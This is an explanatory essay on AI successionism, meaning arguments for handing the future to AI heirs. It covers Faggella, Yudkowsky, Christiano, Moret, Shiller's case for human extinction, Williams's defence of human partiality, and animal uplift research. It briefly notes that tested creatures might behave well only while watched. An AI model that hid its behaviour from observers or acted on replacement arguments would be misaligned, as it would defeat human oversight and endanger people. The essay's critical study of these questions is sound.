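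Daniel Faggella wants his "worthy successor" to go far beyond us. His podcast explores which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", according to its own description in The Trajectory's *Susan Schneider*. He usually asks that a successor have consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026) describes Faggella's related idea of "potentia" as something like the spark of life, which we have a duty to pass to a superior species before stepping aside.

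The three standards disagree about quite simple cases. The verdicts below apply them as stated, though each writer might want to add something.

| Future | Alexander | Hoel | Faggella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human settlers who live much as people do now, for a million years | acceptable | acceptable | falls short, since nothing new develops |
| Conscious, peaceful AIs whose art no human could follow | acceptable | fails | acceptable if they keep developing |
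| One conscious mind the size of a planet | doubtful | fails | acceptable if it keeps developing |
| Unconscious machines that write good plays | fails | fails | fails |

Faggella's standard hardly tests for likeness of values, because it doesn't compare a descendant's values with those of any living person. The founders themselves would make poor heirs under it.

### Losing a single value

A distance rule assumes that a small difference in values does little harm. Yudkowsky denies this in *Value Is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind that shares almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. If that mind controlled the future, it might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might love the feeling of making a discovery or meeting the perfect partner but not care whether either was real, so its future would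 contain those feelings without real discoveries or partners.

Yudkowsky gives no formula, but comparing an average with a product illustrates his point. Suppose a future is scored from 0 to 1 on each of ten values and gets 1 on all of them except boredom, where it gets 0. Its worth is 0.9 if we average the scores and 0 if we multiply them. Yudkowsky claims that several values, though not necessarily all, can reduce a future's worth to nothing in this way when they are missing. On the steward's questionnaire, boredom might receive two points out of a hundred, so a mind that lacked it but was otherwise an average founder would be 0.02 from the reference group. It would pass more comfortably than Juno and much more comfortably than Anselm.

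He expects a good future to be strange and doesn't ask that people stay as they are. He thinks that welcoming strangeness is itself one of the human values a mind would have to inherit. He claims that nearly all possible minds would turn the universe into something dull, so the inheritance must cover human values in detail.

The argument is strongest when one mind shapes everything. In a world of many minds, somebody who never gets bored is a harmless neighbour, because others would supply the variety that person did not care for. So fragility is a reason to be extremely careful about the values of the steward, or of any heir who would hold all the power. It is a much weaker reason to exclude ordinary members for having unusual tastes.

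### How different an heir can be

In his 2024 essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies Yudkowsky's argument to humans. If a powerful mind that pursued slightly wrong values to the limit would produce a nearly worthless universe, then other people's values are a danger too. If one of two people with different values had unlimited power and went on reflecting for a thousand years, the other might find the result empty. Someone who fears AIs on these grounds has to explain why a human stranger would be safe.

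One answer is that humans would converge if they reflected under good conditions, because they share a psychology. They may, but nobody has tested this, and Carlsmith is doubtful. Another answer is that humans have ways of living with people whose values they don't share, such as tolerance, property, promises and leaving each other alone. Carlsmith gives these considerable weight elsewhere in the same series of essays. They are a reason to think that no single set of values, human or artificial, should control everything. In The Trajectory's podcast episode *Joe Carlsmith*, where Faggella interviews him, the successor is "A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization", which many minds would make up together.

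In *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano distinguishes whether an AI's experiences matter from whether we should be glad for it to control the future, two questions that people tend to confuse. A mind might deserve kindness and still be a terrible heir. Christiano uses "good successor" for an AI to which we should be glad to hand over control. He argues that finding out which AIs qualify would be useful, because people who could not make an AI do what they wanted might still be able to build a good successor.

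His proposal for creating such an AI starts from aliens. Intelligent creatures that evolved elsewhere would differ from us in many ways, but it seems far from obvious that the universe would be worthless in their hands. People could in principle evolve such creatures inside a computer, give them power over a simulated civilisation, and watch what they did. If they treated it generously, we would have some reason to be generous to them, since we would want whoever had power over us to reason in the same way.

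The experiment would need enormous computing power, and clever creatures might guess that they were being watched and behave well only while it benefited them. The experiment would also create, and perhaps then switch off, whole populations that could suffer. Still, Christiano's proposal changes what the steward should measure. A species that shares almost none of our tastes might be a good heir because it deals fairly with those who are weaker, which is close to Alexander's condition about force. Christiano has argued in later forum discussions that even a very slight concern for existing creatures could be enough to keep humans alive and well, because looking after one planet would take a tiny share of a galaxy's resources, but the steward's questionnaire would barely detect so slight a concern.

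A newsletter post from Forethought, a research organisation, gives another reason for optimism about AIs that reflect carefully. If some things are objectively valuable, then on many philosophical views they are the things we would want after ideal reflection, so such AIs would not pursue anything foreign to us. If nothing is objectively valuable, the AIs will produce an upgraded version of human values. The second half of the argument works only if the AIs begin with human values or something close to them, which people who fear them doubt.

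Robin Hanson replies to all such fears that biological descendants' values drift too. This is a fair objection to people who hold only machines to the fixed standard of the founders' values. If a drift of 0.05 a generation is tolerable in Tomas's line, it is tolerable in Juno's. But someone could just as consistently worry about both lines, and Juno's could drift further because no human brain limits it.

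### The successionist movement

Since 2025 journalists have reported on people who would welcome an artificial heir and are trying to persuade others. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them AI successionists. Its reporter, Sigal Samuel, attended an invitation-only symposium that Faggella organised at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

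Faggella told the symposium that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it like a torch that something else might carry further. He objected to tying our moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes". A biologist in the audience wanted AI to work out how to merge humans with machines and then control its own evolution, and he expected only a select group of people to make the transition. Another audience member, a researcher from a large AI company, said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

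The researcher's remark is the closest these reports come to an argument from likeness of values, and it is a weak one. A system trained on human text can describe mercy very well, but it could do so by predicting what merciful people write, without caring about mercy. To support his conclusion, he would need evidence of how the AI uses its power when being merciful requires giving something up.

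The movement's size is hard to judge. Samuel saw people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the symposium, along with staff of think tanks that shape American policy, and concluded that the view isn't fringe. The organisers let her name only the keynote speakers. Some who attended, such as Carson, didn't share the view. Shapiro, who says he once held it, called its supporters a "growing, but still small" chorus in November 2026. None of these reports includes a count or a poll.

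Support from well-known scientists predates the label. In one of Faggella's interviews, The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, the astrophysicist treats humanity as a stepping stone. He thinks the true tragedy would be wasting the chance to start a more varied future, not losing our species. Richard Sutton, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

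Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the new label hides a larger group, who reject replacement by separate machines but want radically transformed versions of themselves to take over from the biological species. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". In the passage that Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* reproduces, he wrote that humans could either start up digital intelligence and then fade away or merge with it, and that merging was probably the best case. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, gives the investor Peter Thiel as another example. When an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for some time before saying yes, and then explained that he wanted people to be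 able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

The two groups would give a steward different rules. Those who want to be transformed rely mainly on continuity of mind, so they could object if an admirable machine took their place. Successionists in the narrow sense don't require continuity. Many of them also reject likeness to human values as a test, since they expect AIs to become morally better than we are and think it wrong to hold AIs to our standards.

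Public remarks do not always make clear which of these a person means. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us. The post could also mean that the machines go to the stars while humans stay at home and flourish. A steward given this as an instruction would need to know which he meant before acting.

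## Moral status without kinship, and the case for favouring humans

Suppose the steward finds a mine on the far side of the Moon where ten thousand digital minds sort ore. The company that built them went bankrupt a century ago, and nobody alive has heard of these minds. They don't care about human art or companionship. Each is in pain for most of the day and wants the work to stop.

Descent by making would admit these minds, but only because a human company happened to build them. If they had come from another star, the rule would exclude them, though they would suffer just as much. Many philosophers conclude that any being that can suffer and has aims of its own has moral status, and that ancestry adds nothing to that status. This could mean only that the steward should relieve the ore-sorters' pain, or that it should also let their wishes help determine what it does.

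### Every sentient being in the base

Yudkowsky's extrapolation base contained the humans alive at the start. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* expands it to all present and future sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences. The steward would extrapolate their wishes in the same way, by enhancing models of their minds rather than the minds themselves. A squirrel's model might form opinions about government, for example, while the squirrel itself stayed the same. Moret admits that nobody knows what an extrapolated squirrel would want.

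Moret's main argument is that extrapolating only human wishes gambles with the interests of animals and digital minds. If a laboratory extrapolated only the wishes of its chief executive, or only those of men, the result might turn out well, because the chief executive might come to care about everybody after enough reflection. But few people would accept that gamble on behalf of those left out. Moret thinks the odds are worse for animals and digital minds. People tend to care less about beings unlike them, and factory farming shows how much suffering they will cause for a small benefit to themselves.

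The possible harm is also larger. Moret is most concerned about *s-risks*, which are risks of far more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, where they would suffer hunger and disease. A superintelligence might run huge numbers of simulations containing suffering minds, or use pain to control its own subprograms. The victims are more likely to be non-human than human. Digital minds are easy to copy, and a population of suffering animals can sustain itself without anyone's help, whereas suffering humans resist, complain or stop having children.

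All this supports giving non-humans strong protection. It supports giving them a share in the extrapolation only if a rule against causing suffering would protect them less reliably. Moret thinks it would, because with a share, the victims' own wishes would count against the harm automatically, without anyone having to care about them.

### How likely a mind has to be

Nobody can be sure which beings are sentient, so Moret proposes that the base include every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience. All else equal, some chance of harming a being is worse than none, so doubt about its sentience does not justify leaving it out.

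But adding anything to the base reduces the influence of those already in it, so all else is not equal. Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 8 trillion programs of one design, and each program has a 1 per cent chance of being sentient. If everything above the threshold counts equally, the programs have a thousand times the humans' influence. Even if the steward multiplied each program's influence by its chance of sentience, which Moret does not propose, the programs would outweigh the humans by ten to one. Since the programs share a design, probably either all of them feel something or none do. In that case, there is a 99 per cent chance that the steward would be giving most of the decision to machines that feel nothing, which would be a far worse mistake than sparing them pain they could not feel.

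Future beings enter Moret's base when they come into existence, and at any moment the steward acts on the extrapolated wishes of everyone who exists then. Moret rejects a rule that would have the steward satisfy whoever exists after it has acted. Under that rule, the steward could create trillions of minds that wanted only to look at the number seven, show it to them, and score almost perfectly while neglecting everyone else. Under Moret's version, the steward would create such minds only if the beings already in the base wanted them, and those beings' extrapolated selves would know that every newcomer gets a say.

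That closes one loophole, but minds that somebody creates in order to hurt them have no influence until they exist. Moret expects the steward to step in almost at once, though a short, terrible ordeal could end before its victims' wishes counted.

### Wolves, voters and near misses

A wolf wants to eat deer, so its extrapolated wishes might be violent. Moret replies that the deer's wishes would be included too, and that the wish to escape extreme suffering is probably the strongest any creature has. If fulfilling predators' wishes would cause suffering on a vast scale, the wishes of their many victims would weigh against it. This reply is persuasive for wishes that cause suffering, but less so for strange wishes that hurt nobody, such as a preference for covering the Earth in spiders' webs, which humans would still dislike.

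Another complaint is that the scheme is undemocratic, because most people would vote against giving animals equal influence. Moret replies with a principle from democratic theory, that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to a say in it. The present electorate is also a poor guide to who should be included. If designers had fixed the base a few centuries ago according to what felt natural at the time, they would have left out many powerless humans. Simplicity is not a strong reason to limit the base to living humans, because it would favour a base of one person even more.

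Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, objects that extrapolation would replace humanity with an enhanced version designed by an AI. Moret thinks this confuses the models with the people. Wiser models would guide the steward, but they would have no obvious reason to want the original people dead.

Moret takes the practical dangers more seriously. A steward that valued digital minds might create many of them and fail to notice their suffering. An error might even reverse the goal, so that the steward worked against what every sentient being wants. A less generous goal would do less damage if it went wrong in these ways. And if powerful people already preferred a human base, campaigning for a wider one might provoke a backlash that left non-humans worse off. Moret concludes that the wider base would be much better if it worked, but that it is unclear whether anyone should try to build it.

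### A coalition of those who must cooperate

The possibility of a backlash suggests a different account of what the base is for. Arbital defended a human base partly on the ground that humans can help or obstruct the project and animals can't. In a later forum discussion, one participant said that each of us would ideally like the steward to follow our own values alone, but we share control because we need other people to cooperate, or at least not to fight us for it. On this view, people are included in the base because their cooperation is needed, not because of their moral worth. Animals could still be protected, because the wishes of people who love them would count along with everyone else's.

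With this, leaving animals out no longer looks like an insult. It also explains why extrapolating the values of spiders seems absurd even to people who would never hurt one. In the same discussion, someone asked whether a base of half humans and half spiders would be better than a fully human one, given that spiders might value a world full of prey dissolving in silk. Even the person who had been arguing for non-humans said no. He wanted to admit only beings with minds roughly like ours, such as those who could join the Federation in *Star Trek*.

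The coalition argument has trouble explaining equal shares, however. As Christiano noted under Arbital's article, equal shares take influence away from the powerful, and another participant thought a deal among a few powerful people was by far the most likely outcome. The defender answered that simplicity has its own value in a dangerous negotiation. Everyone can check whether the steward's instructions say "one living human, one share", while a more complicated formula gives each faction something to fight over. That is a good reason for a truce on those terms, but it supports equal shares only because people can agree on them, and a different balance of power might make a different rule easier to agree on. If digital minds ran half the power stations, for example, the rule would have to include them, whether or not they felt anything.

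### Beings that no member cares about

The ore-sorters on the Moon can neither help nor hinder anyone, so whether a coalition protects them depends on the kind of care its members have.

If some members want nothing anywhere to suffer, their wish covers minds they have never heard of. Suppose 2 per cent of members want this and would each give up a twentieth of their share. The steward could then spend a thousandth of all resources on such minds, which is probably plenty for ten thousand ore-sorters but would be far too little for ten trillion.

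If members care only about particular creatures, such as dogs, whales and their own uploads, the ore-sorters get nothing. And if some members want the ore, they will use their influence to keep the mine open. Farm animals are in this position now, because most people say they dislike cruelty but many also want cheap meat.

A defender of the coalition can reply that people's extrapolated wishes would be kinder than their present ones. The defender might add that if nobody cares about the ore-sorters even after ideal reflection, nobody is left to call the result wrong. But the ore-sorters would call it wrong if anyone asked them, and their inability to enforce the complaint does not answer it. The same is true of slaves in a republic where everyone who could have blocked the constitution agreed to it.

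The argument establishes whose agreement the steward's builders need, but not that everyone else lacks a claim. The builders could accept a human base and still ask the coalition to agree at the start that the steward will not torture anything that can probably feel. People who would never give a squirrel a vote might readily agree to this, especially before anyone has invested in the mine.

### Shiller's case for replacing ourselves

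Concern for every sentient being might seem to threaten only people's profits, but it can be turned against humanity's existence. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should arrange our own extinction to make room for artificial beings with better lives. He relies on five claims:

1. We will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
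2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. Land, energy and effort are limited, and they would produce more well-being if we spent them on these beings than on humans.
4. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should do it, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could end in relative comfort.

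Shiller rules out force and suicide. Each generation could have fewer children, or none, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He does not want to stop anyone from having a baby. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty, saying only that it would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

The first two claims may be false. Nobody knows whether machines can be conscious, and engineers can't yet make AI systems reliably do what they are told, so they have little reason to expect that removing cruelty will be easy. But a defender of humanity who relies only on these doubts would have to agree to be replaced if engineers one day built kind, happy and conscious machines.

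The claim about limited resources is no stronger. Settling space would leave room for both humans and machines, but a planet full of people could instead support many more machines, or much happier ones.

### Where the argument can be stopped

The claim about future generations, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, looks easier to deny. Some forum critics of replacement argue that it can be bad to create a miserable being, but that failing to create a happy one wrongs nobody. If we never build the happy machines, they will not exist to be wronged.

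Shiller answers with the example of climate change. Burning a lot of fuel today changes who meets whom and which children are born. The people who suffer from the heat a century later therefore owe their existence to the policy that caused it, and if their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off. Most of us still think the policy is wrong. The reason must be that it produces a lower level of well-being than we could have chosen, whoever has it. Choosing a higher level should then be good for the same reason. Shiller adds that if we counted future harms but not future benefits, we would have to reject nearly every large policy, since almost all do some harm in the long run.

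A critic could respond that we owe a decent life to whoever will exist. On this view, the fuel-burning is wrong, but we don't have to bring the happiest possible beings into existence. This is reasonable, but its defenders have to explain why a merely decent world is good enough when we could have a splendid one with almost no extra sacrifice.

A defender of humanity must reject the claim that replacement would do us little harm. Shiller counts discomfort and loneliness among the harms, and argues that the last generation could avoid both. He recognises that people want humans always to exist, but finds no weighty justification for that wish. A defender has to say that the end of her own kind is a great loss to her, even if she lives comfortably among friendly robots until she dies.

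Someone who favours humans can't make the case by listing what is good about human life. Shiller considers the objection that struggle and imperfection give our lives depth, and replies that artificial beings could be imperfect too. He can reply the same way to any good she names, because he assumes from the start that machines can have whatever matters morally. She has to argue that what she wants to keep is valuable partly because it is hers.

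If that loss counts for anything, Shiller's own principle may not justify extinction. When machines already have 99.99 per cent of all resources, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, giving them the rest would increase their total by about a ten-thousandth and leave humanity with nothing. That is hardly a great benefit for a comparatively small sacrifice. Shiller could answer that a hundredth of a per cent of a galaxy might support trillions of happy lives. The dispute would then be over how much to reserve for humans, and few defenders of humanity would be content with 0.01 per cent.

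People can also have reasons to build artificial successors without wanting to be replaced by them. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that such offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. Artificial offspring can serve that purpose while living alongside human children.

### Williams on taking the human side

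Critics call a preference for one's own species *speciesism*, by analogy with racism. Bernard Williams answers the charge in *The Human Prejudice*. A University of Oregon notice for a lecture version of the essay, also titled *The Human Prejudice*, quotes him as saying that the accusation rests on "a deep misconception", an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe.

Critics of favouring humans object that humans are not really more important than other creatures. Williams asks to whom they would be more important. He argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans rank either above chimpanzees or level with them. People who help a stranger because she is human need not believe that there is one, since they are expressing what matters to them from the only point of view they have.

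Williams tests this by imagining wise, benevolent aliens who are better than we are at running things and who propose to manage our affairs. Some people would want to consider the proposal on its merits. He thinks it would be fair to ask these people which side they were on.

Asking which side we are on is a strong reply to Shiller, who invites us to judge our own extinction as if we were not a party to it. A racist, though, can ask the same question. Williams's defenders can answer that racists usually support their loyalty with false claims about the other race's intelligence or character, while loyalty to humans needs no such claim. But a racist could give up the false claims and keep the loyalty, and most people would still condemn him. If so, loyalty needs limits that come from something other than loyalty itself.

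A steward isn't human, so it can't favour Tomas out of fellow feeling. It can still favour him as a trustee favours the family that appointed her, without thinking the family better than its neighbours. Her role doesn't allow her to do the neighbours serious harm for a small benefit to the family.

### Ruth's family and a faster evolution

The forum essayist who imagined llamas displacing their chimpanzee keepers bases her opposition to replacement on family. She prefers her relatives to randomly chosen people with similar traits, and would not have them sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. She agrees that a theory on which only biological humans have value would be hard to justify. But she prefers her own kind, and expects most readers to prefer theirs.

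She calls the preference hardwired, which is a weak defence of it. One commenter replied that he also has a hardwired wish to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to resist it. A better defence is that most people still endorse family love when they think about it. Ruth, for example, does not see her love for Tomas as a bias she would get rid of if she could.

The essayist accepts gradual change, provided that each generation comes from the one before and endorses the next. A critic asked her about a faster case, in which a computer runs uploads of her and her family, simulates their descendants' evolution at enormous speed, and lets the distant descendants out to repopulate the Earth. The essayist thinks this might be fine, but only if the simulation has no errors, the uploads really are her family, and everybody along the way lives a full life, because she values her children for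 themselves and not as a means of producing grandchildren. She is unsure about editing her own genes one at a time until she became her own remote descendant, but would perhaps accept it if she could reflect on every step and endorse it.

Her answers make partiality seem less crude. If a simulated lineage is acceptable, neither flesh nor the pace of change can be what matters. She wants an unbroken line in which nobody is merely a stage towards what comes next. A steward could apply that rule to Tomas's descendants, but how it applies to Juno is less clear. Ruth made Juno, taught it for twenty years and loves it. The commenter who mentioned his wish to hurt opponents also said he would consider a successor only after meeting it and feeling the joy he feels watching a child play. By that standard, Ruth might reasonably count Juno as family while her neighbours did not.

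Endorsing each step is also weaker protection than it sounds. Another commenter recalled that when he was younger he fought for months against changes of outlook that he now fully approves of. If people approve of changes only afterwards, the steward can't use their approval to decide which changes to allow.

### Plastic forests and comforting stories

Other critics have tried to show what is wrong with successionism in general. In 2026, a forum writer distinguished a version in which humans stop steering the future from one in which the future contains no human experience at all. Someone might accept an incorruptible AI civil service, which goes a little way towards the first, but find the second appalling.

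The same writer tells a story in which a salesman asks a woman walking in a forest what she likes about it. She mentions the greenness, the birds and the smell, and he offers her plastic trees that are greener, with louder birds and a stronger smell. He has treated her attempt to describe the forest as a specification. The story is a warning about Shiller's first claim, because a designer who builds minds with "every morally relevant trait" is also working from a list, and an omission could be fatal.

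The comparison with a plastic forest fails as an argument against every possible successor. One reader pointed out that a plastic forest is an obviously bad one, and described a better one with no ticks and redwood-sized trees that bore peaches and walnuts. He would gladly have replaced some existing woods with it, but not all of them, because he valued variety. That attitude is sensible for artificial successors too, but it requires someone to preserve existing humanity.

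The writer answers successionism by appealing to a kind of territorial instinct. People may defend their own lineage without first proving that it is the best use of matter. Readers asked what would stop an AI from claiming the same right to the whole galaxy. The right therefore needs a limit, just as a family's right to keep its own house doesn't entitle it to everyone else's.

An earlier post, from 2025, attributed successionism's appeal to the discomfort it relieves. People who build AI often know the arguments that it could end in disaster, and want to think of themselves as good. Believing that replacement is noble or inevitable removes the conflict. This explanation is plausible, and it gives people in the industry a reason to be suspicious of the belief if they find it soothing. It doesn't refute Shiller's argument, since a comforting conclusion can still be true. As one commenter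 noted, people can explain away fear of AI just as easily, by saying that those who fear it enjoy possessing a terrible secret.

### Heirs who may feel nothing

The ore-sorters can suffer but have no family tie to anybody, and a successor could also have a family tie but be unable to suffer. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose humanoid robots that would each learn to be a particular person by absorbing that person's posture, voice, knowledge, tastes and affections. The robot would receive the person's memories as stories, pictures, sounds and smells, without a brain scan. They take the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot will replace her dying daughter.

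Unlike Shiller, Lavazza and Vilaça think that humans collectively have absolute value and that we should prevent their extinction. They see the robots as a fallback for a slow catastrophe, such as irreversible climate change or successive incurable viruses. The robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça believe they would still preserve part of what makes humanity valuable. They say the robots could behave morally, carry on human culture, and perhaps restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like us. Since there would probably be too few robots to copy everyone, a person or an algorithm would have to choose whom to copy.

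The commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* objects that the effort would be better spent on preventing extinction. It argues that the robots would be poor insurance against a hostile superintelligence, because any network of friendly machines strong enough to protect them could presumably have protected us. It concedes that prevention might fail, and that refusing to plan for failure could be irresponsible.

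The commentary mainly doubts the value of what would survive. If memories and intentions can exist without experience, and psychological continuity is enough for survival, a person might literally live on as an unconscious machine. Few of us would choose extra decades as a sleepwalker, even if we wrote a brilliant novel during them, and fewer still if nobody would ever consciously read it. A world of unconscious systems advancing chess and science with no one to notice also seems to have little value.

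This is a strong reply to most of the proposal, but it does not refute the point that the robots could be useful to others. A machine that restarted life would do something enormously valuable if the new creatures could feel. According to the commentary, the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious. If individual people also survived as those successors, extinction could be "benign", because the species would end without its members dying.

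The robots show how resemblance can mislead a steward. A copy of Ruth that talked like her and seemed to love the orchard as she did would win sympathy that the ore-sorters could not. But if the copy feels nothing, the ore-sorters have a better claim to the steward's help.

### What a relative can claim

Much of the dispute comes from using one rule to decide both what the steward owes a being that can suffer and what it owes a relative. The ore-sorters' pain matters whether or not they have a human ancestor. The steward should close the mine, find out what they want and leave them free to pursue it. If it continues to govern them, they may also deserve a say in the decisions that affect them. These duties do not make the ore-sorters humanity's descendants or oblige the founders to leave them the Earth.

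Tomas's great-grandchildren and the ore-sorters have equally strong claims not to suffer. As descendants, the great-grandchildren may also have a claim that the steward keep a place for them, pass on what the founders left, and not let the line end merely because somebody else could use the space more efficiently. Shiller's argument leaves out this second claim. A defender of humanity can rely on this claim without denying that machines can matter.

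The additional claim works like a parent's partiality. Ruth may pay for Tomas's education even if the money would do more good for a stranger's child, but she may not put that child to work in a mine to fund it. The steward could likewise spend first on protecting everyone who can suffer, then favour the founders' descendants with what remains.

Caring for ten thousand ore-sorters would leave almost all of the budget, but even modest care for each of ten trillion might use it up. The founders would then have to decide how much to hold back for their own descendants while others were still in need.

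## Uplifted animals

Kito, the chimpanzee in Ruth's household, can suffer, so the steward owes him at least what it owes the ore-sorters. It is harder to say whether he also has a relative's claim. None of his ancestors belonged to the founding population, but people gave him the mind he uses to read and do his job, and he lives in a human family. Suppose he has a sister, Sela, who was never uplifted and lives in a sanctuary.

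| Rule | Kito | Sela | Juno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological descent | no | no | no |
| Descent by making | yes, if altering a mind counts as making it | no | yes |
| Continuity of mind | no | no | no |
| Likeness of values | probably | probably not | yes, if the limit is 0.30 |
| Moral status | yes | yes | only if it can suffer or has aims of its own |

Kito does not count as a descendant under continuity of mind, because his memories lead back to a young chimpanzee, not to a founder. Under moral status he counts, but so does his sister Sela, since she feels pain and fear. According to *Response to the ISSCR guidelines on human–animal chimera research*, many theorists base full human status on abilities such as rationality and autonomy, and on that view the uplift gave Kito a stronger claim than Sela's. But only descent by making and likeness of values could include him and exclude her.

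Kito is a less clear case of descent by making than Juno. Ruth built Juno out of things that had no mind, whereas Kito had a mind, a mother and a temperament before anyone treated him. He meets Roden's definition of a wide human descendant, because a technical process that people ran made him what he is. But if any human shaping were enough, dachshunds and dairy cows would count as descendants too, because people shaped them by breeding.

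### Human genes in monkeys and mice

Nobody has uplifted an animal. The closest experiments add a human gene to an animal, or human cells to its brain, to learn how human brains develop and what goes wrong in disease.

People with two broken copies of the gene *MCPH1* have very small brains. In *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny* (2019), Shi, Luo and colleagues used a virus to insert human copies of the gene into monkey embryos. Of the eight altered monkeys they produced, two died before birth, one died of an unknown cause at 76 days and five survived. The researchers also bred three second-generation fetuses and killed them to examine their brain tissue.

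The altered monkeys' brains were no larger than usual but matured more slowly. Grey matter in the cortex reached its greatest volume 164 days later, on average, than in ordinary monkeys. Human brains also mature slowly, which may give children longer to learn. The altered monkeys did better and reacted faster on a test that required them to remember the colour and shape of a picture for up to 32 seconds. Shi and colleagues call these cognitive data preliminary, and at most five altered monkeys can have taken the test. Three of the five were twins, and all five were delivered by caesarean about a week early, so the gene was not the only difference between the groups. Meng, Lin and colleagues later added a different human gene, *SRGAP2C*, and again found changes in brain development (*Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, 2023).

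In 2020 Heide and colleagues reported putting *ARHGAP11B*, a gene only humans have, into marmosets, which are small monkeys. The review *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* explains that they kept the gene under its own human control sequence so that the animals would not make unnaturally large amounts of its product. The fetuses' neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, grew larger and began to fold at an age when a marmoset's is normally smooth. The study looked only at fetuses, so it can't show whether the marmosets would have been cleverer. Mice with the same gene kept a larger neocortex into adulthood and had better cognitive abilities, according to *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*.

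Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, made a much smaller change, replacing one amino acid in the mouse protein NOVA1 with the one that nearly all living people have and Neanderthals lacked. The mice grew normally and had brains of the usual size for their bodies, but their calls were different, both as pups and as adults. The variant seems to affect how mice vocalise, but it is far from giving them language.

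HARE5 is a stretch of DNA that controls the activity of a nearby gene, *FZD8*. Boyd and colleagues gave mice an added copy of the gene controlled by either the human or the chimpanzee version of HARE5. With the human version, the cells that produce neurons divided faster and the neocortex grew larger. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* cautions that the experiment did not control for where in the genome the added DNA landed. Later work cited in *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* reports that HARE5 changes the behaviour of radial glia, cells that give rise to neurons. But *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* notes that other studies put human versions of fast-evolving regions like HARE5 into mice and found no defects that they could attribute to those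 regions.

### Human brain tissue in rats

In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) grew small clumps of human brain tissue, called organoids, from stem cells and placed them in the brains of newborn rats whose immune systems could not reject them. Scans two months later showed the tissue in 81 per cent of the rats, and over three months it grew ninefold. When the researchers moved a rat's whiskers, about 54 per cent of the human cells they had identified became more active.

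They then tested whether the tissue could affect behaviour. In nine rats the human cells carried a protein that made them fire under blue light. The rats got water if they licked while the blue light was on, but not while a red light was on. After 15 days eight of the nine had learned to lick for blue, while none of nine rats without the protein had. The eight rats had learned to treat activity in the human tissue as a sign that water was available.

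This shows that a rat's brain can use signals from human cells, but it is not evidence that the cells think. The tissue lacked the normal layers of a human cortex, and its gene activity most resembled that of a fetal brain late in pregnancy. Revah and colleagues found no memory problems in the rats and do not claim that the animals became cleverer. *Time to rethink the law on part-human chimeras* reports that mice given human glial cells, which support neurons, did learn and remember better.

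All of this is very far from Kito, because the gains were in abilities that monkeys and mice already have, and no animal began to reason or talk. Wu (2019), in *After many a summer dies the swan*, a commentary on the *MCPH1* monkeys, asks how many gene replacements would turn a chimpanzee into something that could ride the subway without causing panic. Genome sequencing has found more than 3 million differences between chimpanzees and humans but doesn't show which ones matter. Many may have effects too small to detect one at a time, in which case an engineer would have to change a great many together. Shi and colleagues also exclude apes, the animals most writers on uplift have in mind, from the research they recommend.

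### Whether people owe apes an uplift

Official advice is to keep well away from uplift. *Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras* lists British, Japanese and German bodies that recommended tighter limits on research into animals with humanised brains. The philosopher Thomas Baldwin proposed a "Great Ape Test", described in Velcro City's *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris*, under which researchers should stop if altered monkeys start to acquire the abilities of chimpanzees. But uplift might come as a by-product of efforts to raise human intelligence. *I'll be a monkey's uncle* (2011) argues that anyone attempting this would first have to test the method on animals, including chimpanzees. The first animal like Kito could then be a laboratory test subject, uplifted without anyone having decided that uplift was a good idea.

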